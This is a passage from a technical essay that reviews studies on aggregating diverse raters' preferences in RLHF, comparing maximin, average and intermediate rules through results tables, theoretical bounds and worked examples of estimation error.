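They tested this on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Both simulated groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. In the next table, an answer wins if it scores higher by the minority's standard than an answer from a model trained on both groups' true scores.

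| Minority's share | Minority's score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority's score, SharedRep-RLHF | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-percentage-point difference in the second row. When the minority made up at least 15% of the raters, MaxMin-RLHF served it better. At 5%, MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority 0.137 and the majority 0.687, the opposite of what a maximin method should do. Its reward models must have been wrong about which group was worse off or what that group wanted. A shortage of labels can't fully explain this, because the minority did better at 1% than at 5%.

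In a third test, on chatbot dialogues, the minority was better served than the majority. When the minority made up 1% of the raters, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. If the two groups' scores are comparable, this result is worse by the maximin standard, because the worse-off group's score fell.

The method's theory also has problems. Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's estimation error shrinks as the total number of labels grows, however small the group is. This can't be true for a group with a single label, because knowing the shared features isn't enough to work out how much that group cares about each one. Their estimate of how much data maximin needs relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy gives the most varied answers. But adding 10 to all of one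 group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy, so the lemma can't hold in general.

A bound from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, better reflects what sharing can achieve. With $N$ raters who each give $n$ labels, the trained policy's loss is at most proportional to

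$$\sqrt{c_\alpha\left(\frac{k\,L}{N\,n}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{n}\right)},$$

apart from a small extra term. Here $k$ is the number of shared features, $L$ measures how complex they are, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $c_\alpha$ depends on the rule for combining raters. More raters reduce the first part, which is the error in the features. Only more labels per rater reduce the second, which is the error in each rater's own weights.

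### Rules between the average and the minimum

Park and colleagues study a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. A response that gives raters rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ scores

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

The score approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. Positive values of $\alpha$ favour the most satisfied raters. In the back-pain example, F and G each give both raters the same utility, so they score 0.9 and 0.8 for any $\alpha$. The pharmacist, H, scores 0.825 under the average and 0.81 with $\alpha=-1$, and drops below the nurse call, G, once $\alpha$ is less than about −1.7.

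If the rewards are 0–1 expected utilities, the rules with negative $\alpha$ belong to the family of relative fair rules described earlier, in which less reasonable lists of weights have a higher $\varphi(\mu)$. For these rules, $\varphi(\mu)$ is $1/|\alpha|$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of the weights from equal weights. The bound above has the same form for every finite $\alpha$, so as labels accumulate, the loss shrinks at the same rate for all of them. Only the constant $c_\alpha$ changes, and the theorem doesn't give its size.

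Park and colleagues used labels from the five human workers who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. Each worker supplied 5,373 comparisons for training. With Llama 3 8B, reward models for individual workers or for two clusters of workers predicted new labels significantly better than one pooled model. A second experiment trained models with five values of $\alpha$, but it combined scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than the preferences of different people. For that experiment, they report only sample summaries.

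*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares training on the average with training on the minimum. Its language models predict how a group of people would answer survey questions, either as percentages or as a ranking of the options. The groups are countries in one data set and overlapping categories of Americans, such as Protestants and Republicans, in the other. A separate model estimates each group's answers, and the reward measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the prediction matches those estimates.

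Their own method, also called APPA, keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's rewards and gives the group a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. Two groups with running averages of 0.7 and 0.8 would get weights of about 73% and 27%. With many groups, the combined reward is close to a weighted average, so APPA resembles the scheme described earlier for training on a relative fair rule. APPA returns to a plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index averages $1/(1+v^2)$ over the questions, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. Two groups with rewards of 0.88 and 0.72 on every question would barely reach that threshold.

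The next table shows results for the two larger of the three models tested. Each cell gives the lowest group's average score, then the mean over all groups.

| Task and model | Trained on the minimum | Trained on the average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, countries, Gemma 2 2B | 0.808, 0.834 | 0.812, 0.839 | 0.843, 0.861 |
| Percentages, countries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.801, 0.826 | 0.802, 0.826 | 0.834, 0.848 |
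| Percentages, US groups, Gemma 2 2B | 0.828, 0.858 | 0.823, 0.860 | 0.842, 0.872 |
| Percentages, US groups, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.811, 0.856 | 0.824, 0.859 | 0.841, 0.872 |
| Rankings, countries, Gemma 2 2B | 0.420, 0.475 | 0.359, 0.469 | 0.461, 0.511 |
| Rankings, countries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.431, 0.451 | 0.417, 0.526 | 0.487, 0.536 |
| Rankings, US groups, Gemma 2 2B | 0.312, 0.500 | 0.309, 0.518 | 0.315, 0.503 |
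| Rankings, US groups, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.294, 0.434 | 0.270, 0.475 | 0.285, 0.499 |

APPA usually has the highest mean score and the highest score for the worst-served group. The headline 28% improvement for that group compares APPA's 0.461 with 0.359 in the fifth row. But the original Gemma model's lowest score on that task was 0.434. Preliminary fine-tuning on each question's most common answer cut it to 0.329, and all three methods started from there. APPA's gain over the original model was only about 6%.

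The table also contains results that the choice of principle can't explain. In seven of the eight rows, APPA has a higher mean than training on the mean itself. In three rows, training on the minimum left the worst-served group with a lower score than training on the average did. Neither result could occur on the training questions if optimisation were perfect. They could arise from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test questions. Training on the minimum may also help the worst-served group less if it takes the minimum separately for each answer, because the group that does worst on one question often isn't the group with the lowest average. The table therefore compares training procedures and isn't evidence that maximin or averaging is fairer.

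### What remains untested about the 0–1 rules

| Study | Source of the judgments | How groups or raters differed | Scale of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | A sentiment classifier, text length and GPT-4 | Preferred style | Raw outputs of reward models |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Formulas that combine scores for several qualities | Weight on each quality | Raw outputs of reward models |
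| Park and colleagues | Five people's comparisons of summaries | Reasons for disagreement not recorded | No common 0–1 scale described |
| Srewa and colleagues | Estimated survey answers | Opinions that can mix beliefs and values | Similarity from 0 to 1 |

The raw outputs have no common zero, so the group that MaxMin-RLHF treats as worst off may depend on accidents of training. The similarity scores have fixed limits, but they aren't 0–1 normalised utilities. Suppose a question has two options, and the score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the main measure Srewa and colleagues used for countries' percentages. An evenly split group always scores at least 0.69, while a unanimous group can score as low as 0. On this scale, maximin mostly protects groups whose members agree. Normalising would stretch the evenly split group's scores to the full range and could change which group counts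 as worst off.

None of these studies measured beliefs separately from values. The simulated groups were designed to have different tastes. The surveys come closer to the problem raised by raters A and B, because one question asks whether Germany has too much or too little influence in the European Union. The answer depends on how much influence people think Germany has and how much they think it should have, but the reward treats it as a single opinion.

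The experiments therefore don't show how relative utilitarianism or relative maximin would perform when raters disagree about consequences. Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving raters different evidence about how many users follow a home routine, much as Dandekar and colleagues showed people different driving videos. They would record each rater's forecast and 0–1 utilities, then train one model on the sum, one on the minimum and one on merged forecasts. Follow-up data on users would show how much each policy lost because of mistaken forecasts.

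### Why estimation errors lower the minimum

Even when raters' utilities are on a common scale, a developer can only estimate them, and taking the minimum selects the estimate that is too low by the most. Suppose a response is worth exactly 0.8 to every rater, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the estimates stays close to 0.8, but their expected minimum falls as the number of raters grows.

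| Number of raters | Expected average | Expected minimum | Expected average of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The expected drop can change how responses are ranked because it is larger for those whose utilities are harder to estimate. With 100 raters, a response worth only 0.6 to everyone would also have an expected minimum of 0.55 if its errors had a standard deviation of 0.02. Maximin would then not reliably rank the response worth 0.8 above it. A developer who used the minimum could end up favouring familiar, bland answers because raters' reactions to them are easy to predict.

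The estimated minimum also varies more by chance than the average does. Suppose one response is worth 0.80 to all 100 raters and another is worth 0.75, and each rater's value is estimated with a standard error of 0.1. Ranking by the estimated minimum puts the worse response first about one time in five, while ranking by the average does so about once in 5,000. Collecting four times as many labels per rater would typically halve the errors, but the better response's estimated minimum would still average only 0.67, rather than 0.80.

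The last column of the table shows a compromise, which is to average the lowest tenth of the estimates. This is a relative fair rule in which no rater can have more than ten times an equal share of the weight. The score is still too low, but it hardly falls further as the developer adds raters.

Deliberate exaggeration can have the same effect as error. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters divide 100% between two answers. One rater gives the first answer 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule takes the lowest percentage each answer receives and rescales the two results to total 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone rater instead reports 87% for the first answer, it ends up with 60%, which is that rater's true opinion. The exaggeration works however many other raters there are. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect their reports have on others,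 which would make honesty the best strategy in their model.

The usual remedy for estimation error is to average raters within groups and take the minimum over the groups. With 1,000 raters in ten equal groups, the error in each group's average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the expected minimum rises from 0.48 to about 0.785. This assumes independent errors. Averaging doesn't help if a group's reward model makes the same error for every member.

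Grouping also assumes that members want similar things. If a response is worth 0.9 to 90 members of a group and 0.1 to the other 10, the group's average is 0.82. Maximin over groups would treat this group as better served than one in which everybody gets 0.8. With more groups, the averages would hide fewer badly served people, but each group would have fewer labels. Park and colleagues prove a bound in which adding clusters reduces the error from treating different people alike but increases the error from limited data.

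Sorting raters by their labels can also put people with opposite beliefs and values in the same group. Rater B and the earlier Rater C give the same labels on F, G and H, so the procedure in MaxMin-RLHF would have no basis for separating them. If both learned that 30% of users follow the home routine, B would still prefer the home routine to the pharmacist (0.7 to 0.65), but C would prefer the pharmacist (0.65 to 0.3). A single reward model for their group could no longer represent both.
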